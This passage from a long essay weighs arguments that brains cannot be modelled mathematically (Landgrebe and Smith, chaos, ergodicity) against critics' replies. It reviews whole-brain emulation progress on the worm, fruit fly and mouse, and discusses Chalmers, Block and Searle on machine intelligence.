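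The doubling occurs because, if x is sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) is sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Better measurement therefore helps very little, since each extra decimal place in the starting value extends the forecast by only three or four steps. A forecast of 100 steps needs about 30 decimal places.

But over many thousands of steps, both runs spend about 20% of their time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Nearly every starting value leads to the same proportions, though there are exceptions such as 0.75, which the rule turns into 0.75 again. The second run is therefore a good example of the same kind of process, even though it fails completely as a prediction of the first.

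Simon distinguishes a token emulation of a brain, which copies the course of one particular system through time, from a type emulation, which is a new system of the same kind. In his example, perhaps nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, a token emulation of a particular woman would have to say next Tuesday what she says that day, while a type emulation would only have to think as well as a person does. Chaos is a serious obstacle to token emulation, but type emulation is enough for human-level AI, and Simon concludes that premises 4 and 5 do not rule it out. People who hope to live on as digital copies have more reason to worry, although Simon notes that a person can change a good deal and remain the same individual.

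An obvious objection to the comparison is that a simulated hurricane does not blow roofs off. Rapaport answers that some imitations are also the real thing, especially when the thing imitated consists in handling information. For example, a simulated pocket calculator really does add numbers.

The logistic map also shows that a type emulation needs accurate rules. If the 4 in the rule becomes 3.83, an error of about 4%, the number nearly always settles into a repeating cycle of roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. An error in the rule can therefore change the long-run behaviour, which an error in the starting value does not. A simulated brain with slightly wrong rules might have a permanent seizure. Real brains tolerate some variation, since billions of people can think although no two brains are alike, but drugs and illnesses show that this tolerance has limits. Simon concedes that nobody has yet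 shown that a type emulation of human intelligence is possible.

### Why non-ergodic systems might be different

The logistic map is chaotic, but it is also ergodic. A system is ergodic if its possible states don't divide into separate regions that it can never leave. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows from this. Let T be the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and let f be anything that someone might measure. Then for almost every starting state x,

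(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … up to n terms] → E[f] as n grows.

The left-hand side is the average over time in a single run, and E[f] is the average over all possible states, weighted by how common they are. In the logistic map, f could be 1 whenever the number is below 0.1 and 0 otherwise. One long run then gives an average of about 0.2, and so does averaging f at one moment across a million runs that have been going for a while. A single run, if long enough, therefore gives the statistics of nearly all runs.

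In a non-ergodic system the two averages can differ. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate this with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's money grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have about £13,000 on average, because a few very lucky players raise the average, while the typical player has about 50p.

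Landgrebe and Smith think that brains, and the world in which they operate, are far more radically non-ergodic. What people do depends on their distant past as well as the last moment or two, and they keep doing things that nobody has done before, so no sample of past behaviour is representative of what comes next. A modeller of the logistic map can aim to match fixed statistics, but a modeller of the brain would have none to match. The same problem would affect machine learning, in which engineers adjust a program until its average error on a set of examples is small. A small error on the examples guarantees a small error later only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never happens with human intelligence.

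This argument conflates non-ergodicity with change in the distribution. Suppose a shop sells trick coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half only 10%. Someone who buys one at random and tosses it forever will see about 90% heads or about 10%, never the 50% average over all the coins. The process is non-ergodic, but the coins don't change, and anyone who has watched enough of them can model them well. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and a few lines of code can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a simple case and say that real complex systems are different. But then the gamble only explains what "non-ergodic" means, and they need a separate argument that such systems are impossible to model.

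Any obstacle to modelling the brain would have to come from novelty. People, unlike trick coins, learn and invent things, and a model that only reproduces the statistics of recorded behaviour may well fail when somebody does something new. But a brain simulation would follow the processes that produce the behaviour. If one identical twin takes up the violin and the other learns Finnish, their lives will never have the same averages, yet the synapses in both brains change by the same biological rules. A type emulation has to get those rules right, and then it can have its own history, as each twin does. Non-ergodicity gives no reason to think the rules can't be discovered.

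### Coping with storms

Landgrebe and Smith also support their conclusion with what Simon calls the argument from coping. People cope with complex systems such as the weather and the economy. If they did so by computing, they would need adequate and synoptic models of those systems, and no such models exist. So people must cope in some way that a computer can't.

Simon replies that "cope" has to mean the same thing throughout. Individuals don't cope especially well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If using such models counts as coping, coping doesn't require adequate and synoptic models. If using them doesn't count, people don't cope either, and a machine can fail to cope and still be as intelligent as a person.

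Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people often manage without any model. For example, someone catching a high ball watches it and keeps adjusting their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays roughly constant, without calculating where the ball will land. This describes much human skill well, but it doesn't help their argument, because a robot with a camera could follow the same rule. If people get by without accurate predictions, a machine may be able to as well.

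Regular measurement also limits the errors that chaos causes. In the logistic map, someone who measures the number every ten steps, to one part in ten billion, typically has an error of no more than about one part in ten million. Errors grow faster when the number is close to 0 or 1, but even then they never get much above one part in ten thousand before the next measurement. Simon mentions two NASA missions as evidence that people find good enough approximations when they want to. OSIRIS-REx brought back a sample from an asteroid, and DART deliberately crashed into one. DART steered itself by camera during the final approach, so it didn't depend on a perfect forecast made at launch. Chaos prevents long forecasts made without fresh information, but people and robots don't usually have to rely on those.

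Simon also doubts that the human brain is fully complex, because researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. He thinks digital systems may have the seven features too, and gives two examples. The first is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and form patterns that move, collide and grow. The second is a neural network during training, when its settings keep changing and may get stuck far from the best solution. Part of this argument is weak. The Game of Life has "overlaid forces" only if rules inside a program count as forces, and Landgrebe and Smith insist that whatever runs on a computer remains a logic system. But the logistic map also runs on a computer and is chaotic, so a machine can follow strict rules without anyone being able to predict what it will do.

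### How long is never?

Rapaport's main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith claim that modelling the brain is impossible in principle, but argue only that people can't do it at present. Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable by assuming that a program could solve it and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof for brains. Rapaport collects passages in which they say that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", or that people can't model the nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". These statements may be true, but they apply only to present mathematics. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, while no known law forbids a model of the brain.

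They answer that the necessary advance would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith remarked, "We are not holding our breath." As Rapaport says, citing the physicists is an appeal to authority. People eventually invented calculus, even though their hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined it.

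A purely practical obstacle can still defeat the emulation argument for human-level AI. Chalmers's argument requires emulation within centuries, so it would fail if brain models stayed out of reach for another thousand years. Rapaport's criticism reduces the objection from the claim that the brain can never be modelled to the claim that no method now known can model it, which is much weaker but still substantial.

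Saba (2022), in a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, and is convinced by its case that known mathematics can't model mental processes. But he says that "never" is a very long time, and that modelling these processes may require mathematics that nobody has discovered yet. His reply shows that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved AGI impossible, though it can't show that AGI is possible, since the future of mathematics is unknown.

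Saba's other reply is more damaging because it targets premise 3. He argues that people can build things they can't model, such as a program in the language LISP that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, since it would also solve the halting problem, yet they run on ordinary computers. Saba says that nobody can model their behaviour mathematically, which isn't quite right, because a program's text describes exactly how it works. But there is no general way to learn the outcome without running the program. This correction strengthens the reply, because people can build a system by getting its parts and their rules right, without knowing in advance what the whole will do.

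Writing a program that thinks is very hard, even though writing one that behaves unpredictably is easy. Without a model to work from, builders need another way to find the right design, such as the trial and error by which evolution produced brains. Machine learning is one such method, because engineers set up the training but don't write the resulting rules. Landgrebe and Smith answer in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) that a machine can only partially emulate a human being, just as a weather forecast only partially emulates the weather.

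Rapaport accepts that all models are partial but denies that this is a defect. A model that left nothing out would be too unwieldy to use, and people routinely act on incomplete pictures of the world. When Landgrebe and Smith complain that a machine might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, he replies that a person under pressure might do the same. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that whatever a partial model leaves out is essential to intelligence, which the analogue objection also failed to do.

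Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review, also points out that people constantly build things they don't understand. It argues that the book's arguments count more against AI alignment, the effort to make a system's goals fit what people intend, than against AI itself. If an intelligent machine's behaviour couldn't be predicted, no one could formally guarantee that it would be safe.

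### The answer of October 2026

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith criticise the benchmark tests that developers cite as evidence of progress. They also answer two theoretical replies to their book, one from the mathematics of neural networks and the other from physics.

The reply from mathematics relies on the universal approximation theorems. A simple neural network takes in some numbers, passes weighted sums of them through a layer of units, and adds up the results using further weights. In 1989 George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a single layer of units is enough to approximate any continuous function. More exactly, take a continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. There is a network g for which

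|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the range.

Each unit adds a small bend or step to the network's output, and enough of them can approximate any continuous curve, much as short straight lines can approximate a circle. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network can reproduce it to any desired accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem shows only that the right weights exist, not that training on a limited number of examples will ever find them. They are right, so the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is achievable. The network might also need more units than there are atoms on Earth.

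Their remaining objections are weaker. They say that the theorem covers only fixed functions on a bounded range, whereas real situations are open and shifting, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. But human senses have a bounded range, since eyes and ears respond only to certain frequencies and intensities. And a function can stay the same while a person changes, if it takes the person's present brain state and latest sensations as inputs and gives the next state and action as outputs. A student may answer the same question differently after a year at university because the student's brain is in a different state. If chance plays a part, the function can give probabilities. However, a function that takes in a whole brain state would be vastly harder to learn, so the objection about training applies again.

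The reply from physics relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the *Astral Codex Ten* review raised against the book in 2023. The older Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. The argument is that the brain is a finite physical system and physical laws determine how it changes, so a universal quantum computer could simulate it.

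Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is an unproved conjecture, and they add that physics has only very incomplete models of nature. But rejecting the principle for the brain requires some reason to think that the brain does something uncomputable, and they don't offer one. They write that they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They argue instead that nobody can obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting conditions.

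This is a considerable retreat from 2022, when they wrote that the solution was out of reach for reasons of pure mathematics, "not because of any shortcomings in the data". Now the shortage of data is central to their case, and they describe the problem as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They still say that AGI is mathematically impossible, but the claim they defend is close to practical impossibility, which Rapaport said was the most they had shown.

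Landgrebe and Smith argue next that even an exact simulation of one brain couldn't predict an open environment. It would reproduce a single course of events and still have the same trouble with forecasting. But the person whose brain it is can't predict an open environment either. People hold down jobs and bring up children without being able to predict the economy, and an exact simulation that received the same sensations as such a person would respond in the same ways. It would then meet their definition of AGI, which requires only that the machine cope about as well as human beings do.

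Their best point concerns measurement. To apply the physicists' equation to a brain, one would have to specify the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Nobody can do this, and quantum mechanics doesn't even permit a complete measurement of a single unknown state. This is a very strong objection to a perfect token emulation. But engineers simulate bridges and aircraft without tracking their atoms, and Rapaport borrows a similar example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a hot-air balloonist gains nothing from a description of every atom of gas in the balloon and finds the temperature and pressure far more useful. A type emulation of a brain would need some comparable simplification, perhaps at the level of neurons and synapses. Experiments, rather than Landgrebe and Smith's mathematics, will have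 to show whether there is one and whether anyone can measure what it requires.

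## How far attempts to copy brains into computers have got

In 2007 a workshop in Oxford tried to work out what it would take to copy a brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Its central idea was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, if they had a list of its parts and the rules for how each part responds to the others.

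The roadmap depends on the brain having what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour isn't sensitive to the details of its smallest parts. Computers have this property, so a programmer can ignore the exact currents in a chip, but turbulent water doesn't. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if the brain lacks it too, emulating a brain is infeasible. Most people at the workshop guessed that a model would have to include at least the spikes of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside each small section of a cell.

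### Five stages, each with its own difficulty

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what researchers had achieved since the roadmap. Emulating a brain takes five stages, and none of them has been solved.

1. Map the wiring. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map of connections is a connectome. In mammals the correcting is slow and expensive, and the images show little of the brain's chemistry.
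2. Measure how the parts behave. Researchers make a living animal's neurons glow when they are active, or insert electrodes. The glow is usually too slow to show single spikes, and electrodes reach a few thousand cells at most. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, spike by spike.
3. Build the model. Every simulated neuron needs equations, and the equations contain quantities, such as the strength of each synapse, that nobody has measured for most cells.
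4. Run it. For a mammal's brain, the arithmetic is less of a problem than holding all the values in memory and moving them between chips.
5. Compare it with the animal. Researchers have no agreed test of success.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's internal processes, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

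### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested it as an early target. John White and colleagues had published its wiring in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons by hand with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. Nobody has fully emulated the worm in the forty years since its wiring was published.

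Attempts to copy the brain of the worm *C. elegans* into a computer have been limited partly because researchers have measured the electrical properties of very few of its neurons. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. Its makers checked five neurons against recordings from real cells and modelled the others by assuming that neurons with similar functions have similar properties. They then adjusted the synapses until the model's overall activity resembled that of a real worm. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a living one does, but the model doesn't cover any other behaviour.

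Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the worms' biology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. For the type of network that gained most from extra data, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take about 8,400 worms, which is a large number but not an unreasonable one for a well-funded laboratory. The network would still be a simulation in Zanichelli's sense, because it would learn patterns of activity without copying what produces them.

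### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the wiring, and checking the tracing took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. These add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, as real neurons do. A spike in neuron A shifts the voltage of neuron B in proportion to

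W × (number of synapses from A to B) × (+1 or −1).

The sign depends on whether A's neurotransmitter excites or inhibits, and the team used another group's predictions for this. W, the only number they adjusted, is the same for every synapse in the brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second made a neuron that helps extend its mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

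The team then tested the model on feeding and antennal grooming. For example, they switched off a neuron in the model to predict whether this would stop the behaviour, then compared the prediction with experiments on real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. That is impressive for a model with a single adjustable number, and it suggests that much of what these two circuits do depends on which neurons connect to which.

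The model is much less like a fly than the 91% figure may suggest. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. It also can't learn. The tests covered feeding and grooming, which were among the fly's best-understood circuits, so they don't show how well the model would do on courtship or on finding the way home.

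### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly moving in a virtual world. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as calling it "a real uploaded animal".

Eon had connected a brain model based on the fly's wiring to NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body from a Swiss laboratory. Futurism reported that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but this figure came from research on the brain model alone, before it had a body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes neuroscientists' complaints that Eon's video of the simulated fly came without data and that the fly seemed to have no model of a spinal cord. A real fly's equivalent of a spinal cord contains tens of thousands of neurons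 and helps turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Versions of the NeuroMechFly body had already learned to walk without a copied brain, so the video doesn't show how much of the walking came from the copied wiring.

*The digital sphinx*, a scientific reply subtitled "Can a worm brain control a fly body?", made this point by experiment. According to a review published with it, the researchers trained a deliberately absurd combination of brain and body by reinforcement learning, in which a program gets rewards for doing better, and the result still imitated animal behaviour convincingly. A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that the brain model driving it is right. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the affair by calling for agreed criteria for success.

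Eon Systems wrote in its *Announcement* (2026) that a successful upload of a person "should feel like you" and keep your memories. But a fly model in which every synapse has the same strength per contact can't preserve much of what one fly learned. The company also wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to the news article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*.

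### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of its brain that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The MICrONS project, which began in 2016, published this map in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, and the images take up more than a petabyte (a thousand terabytes). By January 2025, people had corrected the software's tracing of about 1,700 axons, so most of the map was still unchecked.

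MICrONS had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, for nearly 20 hours over six days. Researchers can therefore compare a neuron's connections with its activity in the same animal, which is rarely possible.

Wang and colleagues (2025) used 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex to train a deep network that predicts how individual neurons will respond to films the mouse hasn't seen. The network wasn't built from the brain's wiring, so it too simulates activity. Other groups have built models from the cells up. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex with 14.2 billion synapses, but it had no wiring diagram to copy. It placed artificial neurons in a virtual volume, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density was right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result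 was realistic only in a statistical sense.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, has gaps similar to those in a perfect map of the London Underground that comes without a timetable or passenger numbers for each station. The Underground map would show which journeys are possible, but you couldn't use it to predict where the crowds will be at eight in the morning.

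The most obvious omission from electron microscope images is the strength of each synapse. A synapse's size gives a clue, but its strength also depends on which receptor molecules it has and how many, which the images can't show. They also sometimes miss gap junctions.

Chemical modulation is harder still to model. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells not connected by a synapse. Randi and colleagues (2023) measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating neurons with light and watching the others. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes them.

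Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, feed and insulate neurons, and some also affect signalling, but nobody knows how much of this an emulation would need. To learn, an emulation would also have to reproduce the way synapses change with use. A model that copied only the synapses' strengths at the time of the scan might answer questions about the past but be unable to form new memories.

Recording a brain's activity isn't enough to fill these gaps, because many combinations of synapse strengths can produce the same activity, just as many pairs of salaries add up to £60,000. A model may therefore match every recording and still be wrong about the brain, and the error may show only when conditions change. Experimenters can rule out some combinations by switching particular neurons on or off, as Randi's team did. But if many combinations work equally well, the builder of a type emulation may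 not have to find the exact one.

### One neuron as a deep network

Even with the right connections, neurons as simple as those in the fly model may not be enough to reproduce a human brain. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed many random patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. A network needed five to eight layers to match the output well.

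Much of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the cell's voltage is already raised. As a result, inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. With these receptors removed from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

One of the study's successful networks had seven layers with 128 units in each. Running it takes roughly ten million multiplications for every millisecond of simulated activity, or 10¹⁰ a second. Doing this for all 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take about 10²⁰ operations a second. That is hundreds of times what simple spiking neurons need, but the difficulty is only one of computing power, and engineers might well find a more efficient method, since a general-purpose network is an inefficient way to describe a cell. The network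 already ran much faster than the detailed model it was imitating. However, the study compares one model with another, so it can't show that either captures everything a living neuron does.

### The distance to a human brain

The table shows how large the task is for four animals, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column gives the storage needed for one set of images in which each point is 10 nanometres across.

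| Animal | Neurons | Volume | Wiring mapped | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | All | 4–12 terabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | All | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 0.2% | 1 million terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1.2 million mm³ | 0.00007% | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

The human sample is a cubic millimetre from the temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them. The human neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion synapses.

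Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from checking the tracing of its neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, while correcting the tracing by hand would cost $7–21 billion. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron and $86 billion at $1. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a price of about $1 by 2030, but this assumes that software will take over nearly all the checking. Human neurons are also much larger than those of a young fish, so they may cost more to reconstruct.

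Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain depend on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simulation using simple spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ operations a second. Including the currents in each section of each cell raises this to 10²², and tracking individual molecules raises it to 10⁴³, which no foreseeable computer could manage. They forecast that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019 on a more optimistic estimate, or by 2042 on a more cautious one. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed in 2022, but it cost about $600 million.

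Figures in the 2025 report suggest that simple neurons might need somewhat less. Its figures for each mouse neuron are up to 4 million operations a second and up to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons, this comes to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 2.6 petabytes, although human neurons may need more than those of mice. Memory is the greater difficulty. The best single chips in the report hold 288 gigabytes, so thousands of them would have to exchange spikes continually. Researchers have already run networks of nearly human size on large clusters, but these used simplified neurons, and their connections weren't based on a map of a human brain because nobody has one.

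### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's answer

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had predicted trouble of this kind in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), where they argued that research on the mind runs into a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows even as computers get faster. Allen and Greaves also thought that scientists would have to understand human cognition before anyone could build software with human-level intelligence.

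Kurzweil answered the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it comes from the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. He also expected the tools for studying the brain to improve exponentially, as computers had.

Kurzweil was largely right about the tools. In 2018 people took 11.2 hours on average to reconstruct a fly neuron, and a few years later they took 19 minutes to check one. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much neural activity at once as they could in 2008. Even the Allen Institute, which Allen founded for brain research, has added to the evidence by playing a leading role in mapping mouse cortex. Its *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the map as "something long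 thought impossible".

Research on the worm supports Allen's argument. Better tools have given researchers more connectomes and better recordings, but have also revealed hundreds of chemical signals that the models leave out. The 2008 roadmap predicted that a complete emulation of a simple organism would come early, but no one has produced one yet. Kurzweil expected scientists to model all the regions of the human brain during the 2020s, which now looks very unlikely.

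His argument from the genome is weaker than it sounds. The genome can be short because it relies on living cells to grow the brain, and on years of experience afterwards, rather than describing the finished brain. Anyone trying to build a brain from 50 million bytes would have to simulate that growth, which might be harder than mapping an adult brain. The argument does support the more modest claim that the brain's rules may be much simpler than its wiring.

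Allen and Greaves were wrong that advanced software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Scientists still have no settled theory of cognition, but machine learning has since produced systems that write programs and prove theorems. The complexity brake, the growing difficulty of understanding the brain as research advances, has slowed the copying of brains much more than it has slowed AI.

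### Not yet done, or not possible

Nobody has emulated any brain. Some people conclude that the work is unfinished, and others that it can't be done, which Landgrebe and Smith argue on mathematical grounds.

The failures so far give little support to the second conclusion, because no one has yet had the necessary data, which would be the complete wiring, the chemistry and recordings of nearly every neuron, all from the same animal. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. According to the web summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful models of brains with under a million neurons might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

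If researchers collected everything they could about the worm and modelled it in more and more detail, but the model still behaved wrongly, that would be real evidence of impossibility, because it would give them reason to doubt that any workable level of detail is enough. The fly model is a small piece of evidence against impossibility, since very crude neurons were enough to predict a good deal about feeding and grooming.

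Emulating a human brain might also be possible in principle but remain out of reach. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only to a depth of about a millimetre, and no foreseeable method will record every neuron in a living mouse, let alone a person. Anyone emulating a human brain will have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape, chemistry and connections. Researchers can test such inferences in small animals first. One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons, most of the brain, in a single young zebrafish and expects to map the same fish's wiring.

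## Whether a superintelligence needs a brain-like design or a mind

If nobody ever copies a brain into a computer, one way of reaching human-level AI is ruled out. But Good's intelligence explosion only requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and his reasoning doesn't require it to work like a brain. The machine may not need a mind either, if having a mind means understanding or feeling something as well as producing the right answers.

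### Building intelligence without a copy

Chalmers lists three routes to human-level AI besides brain emulation. Programmers could write the whole system by hand, use machine learning, or use artificial evolution, in which they make random changes to a population of programs, keep the ones that perform best and repeat. Chalmers doubts that writing the system by hand will work, but he doesn't rule out learning or evolution. He also admits that every route has disappointed its pioneers, even though many of their predictions didn't look unreasonable at the time.

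People who use learning or evolution to build an AI don't need the equations of the brain, which Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can obtain. They need a way to tell better performance from worse, and the result may work quite unlike a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a chess example in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves very differently from him, by examining around 200 million positions a second. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so Deep Blue's success can't show that every kind of thinking can be replaced by a different method.

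Chalmers adds that an AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer. Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers could try to build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus denied that thinking consists of applying explicit rules to symbols, but his argument left open whether it could arise in networks of simple units whose connections change with learning. Today's leading AI systems are networks of this kind.

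Builders might even exploit physical effects they don't understand. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) recalls experiments from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips with rewirable circuits. Some configurations depended on where the components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. If thought needs some analogue effect that nobody has identified, a similar search might find it.

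Such hardware would probably slow an intelligence explosion. A digital program runs the same way on any suitable machine, so a company can quickly make thousands of copies of an improved system. A system that depends on the quirks of one chip can't simply move to another, so each new machine might need its own training. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computing "mortal computation", because what the system has learned dies with its hardware.

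### Judging intelligence by what a machine does

Chalmers's other reply is to define intelligence by behaviour. For the purposes of his argument, a system's intelligence depends only on the outputs it produces and would produce in other circumstances. A recording of a brilliant lecture is not intelligent by this definition, because it plays the same lecture whatever anyone asks. A machine with superhuman intelligence in this sense would transform the world, whether or not it was conscious.

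In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that seems able to pass the Turing test, though he thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Its makers store every sensible conversation of a certain length. To reply, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and gives its next line.

Nobody could build this machine. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, which implies about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible texts of a thousand letters. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that can converse freely must therefore work out its replies in some other way. But storing the answers to an exam with a few hundred fixed questions is practical, and critics suspect that current AI systems sometimes do well on exams for that reason.

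### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that a simulation of thinking isn't thinking. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and copies out the replies the rules prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything, because a computer also manipulates symbols by rule.

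A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics think this assumes its conclusion, since the man might be running a second mind to which he has no access. The dispute continues, but it makes no difference to Good's intelligence explosion, because Searle grants that the answers are good. If someone passes in a request for a better computer chip and the book is good enough, the man will pass back a better design.

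Block had raised a similar doubt about experience in 1978. He imagined the people of China acting as neurons, each following simple instructions about when to signal by radio, and together controlling an artificial body. Even if the body behaved exactly like a person in pain, he doubted that the nation as a whole would feel pain.

Searle also remarked that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and simulated pain may likewise not be real pain. But a proof or chip design produced by a simulation is still a proof or chip design, just as Rapaport's simulated calculator really does calculate. Someone can therefore agree with Searle about feelings and still expect simulated engineers to do real engineering.

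### Seth's case for living brains

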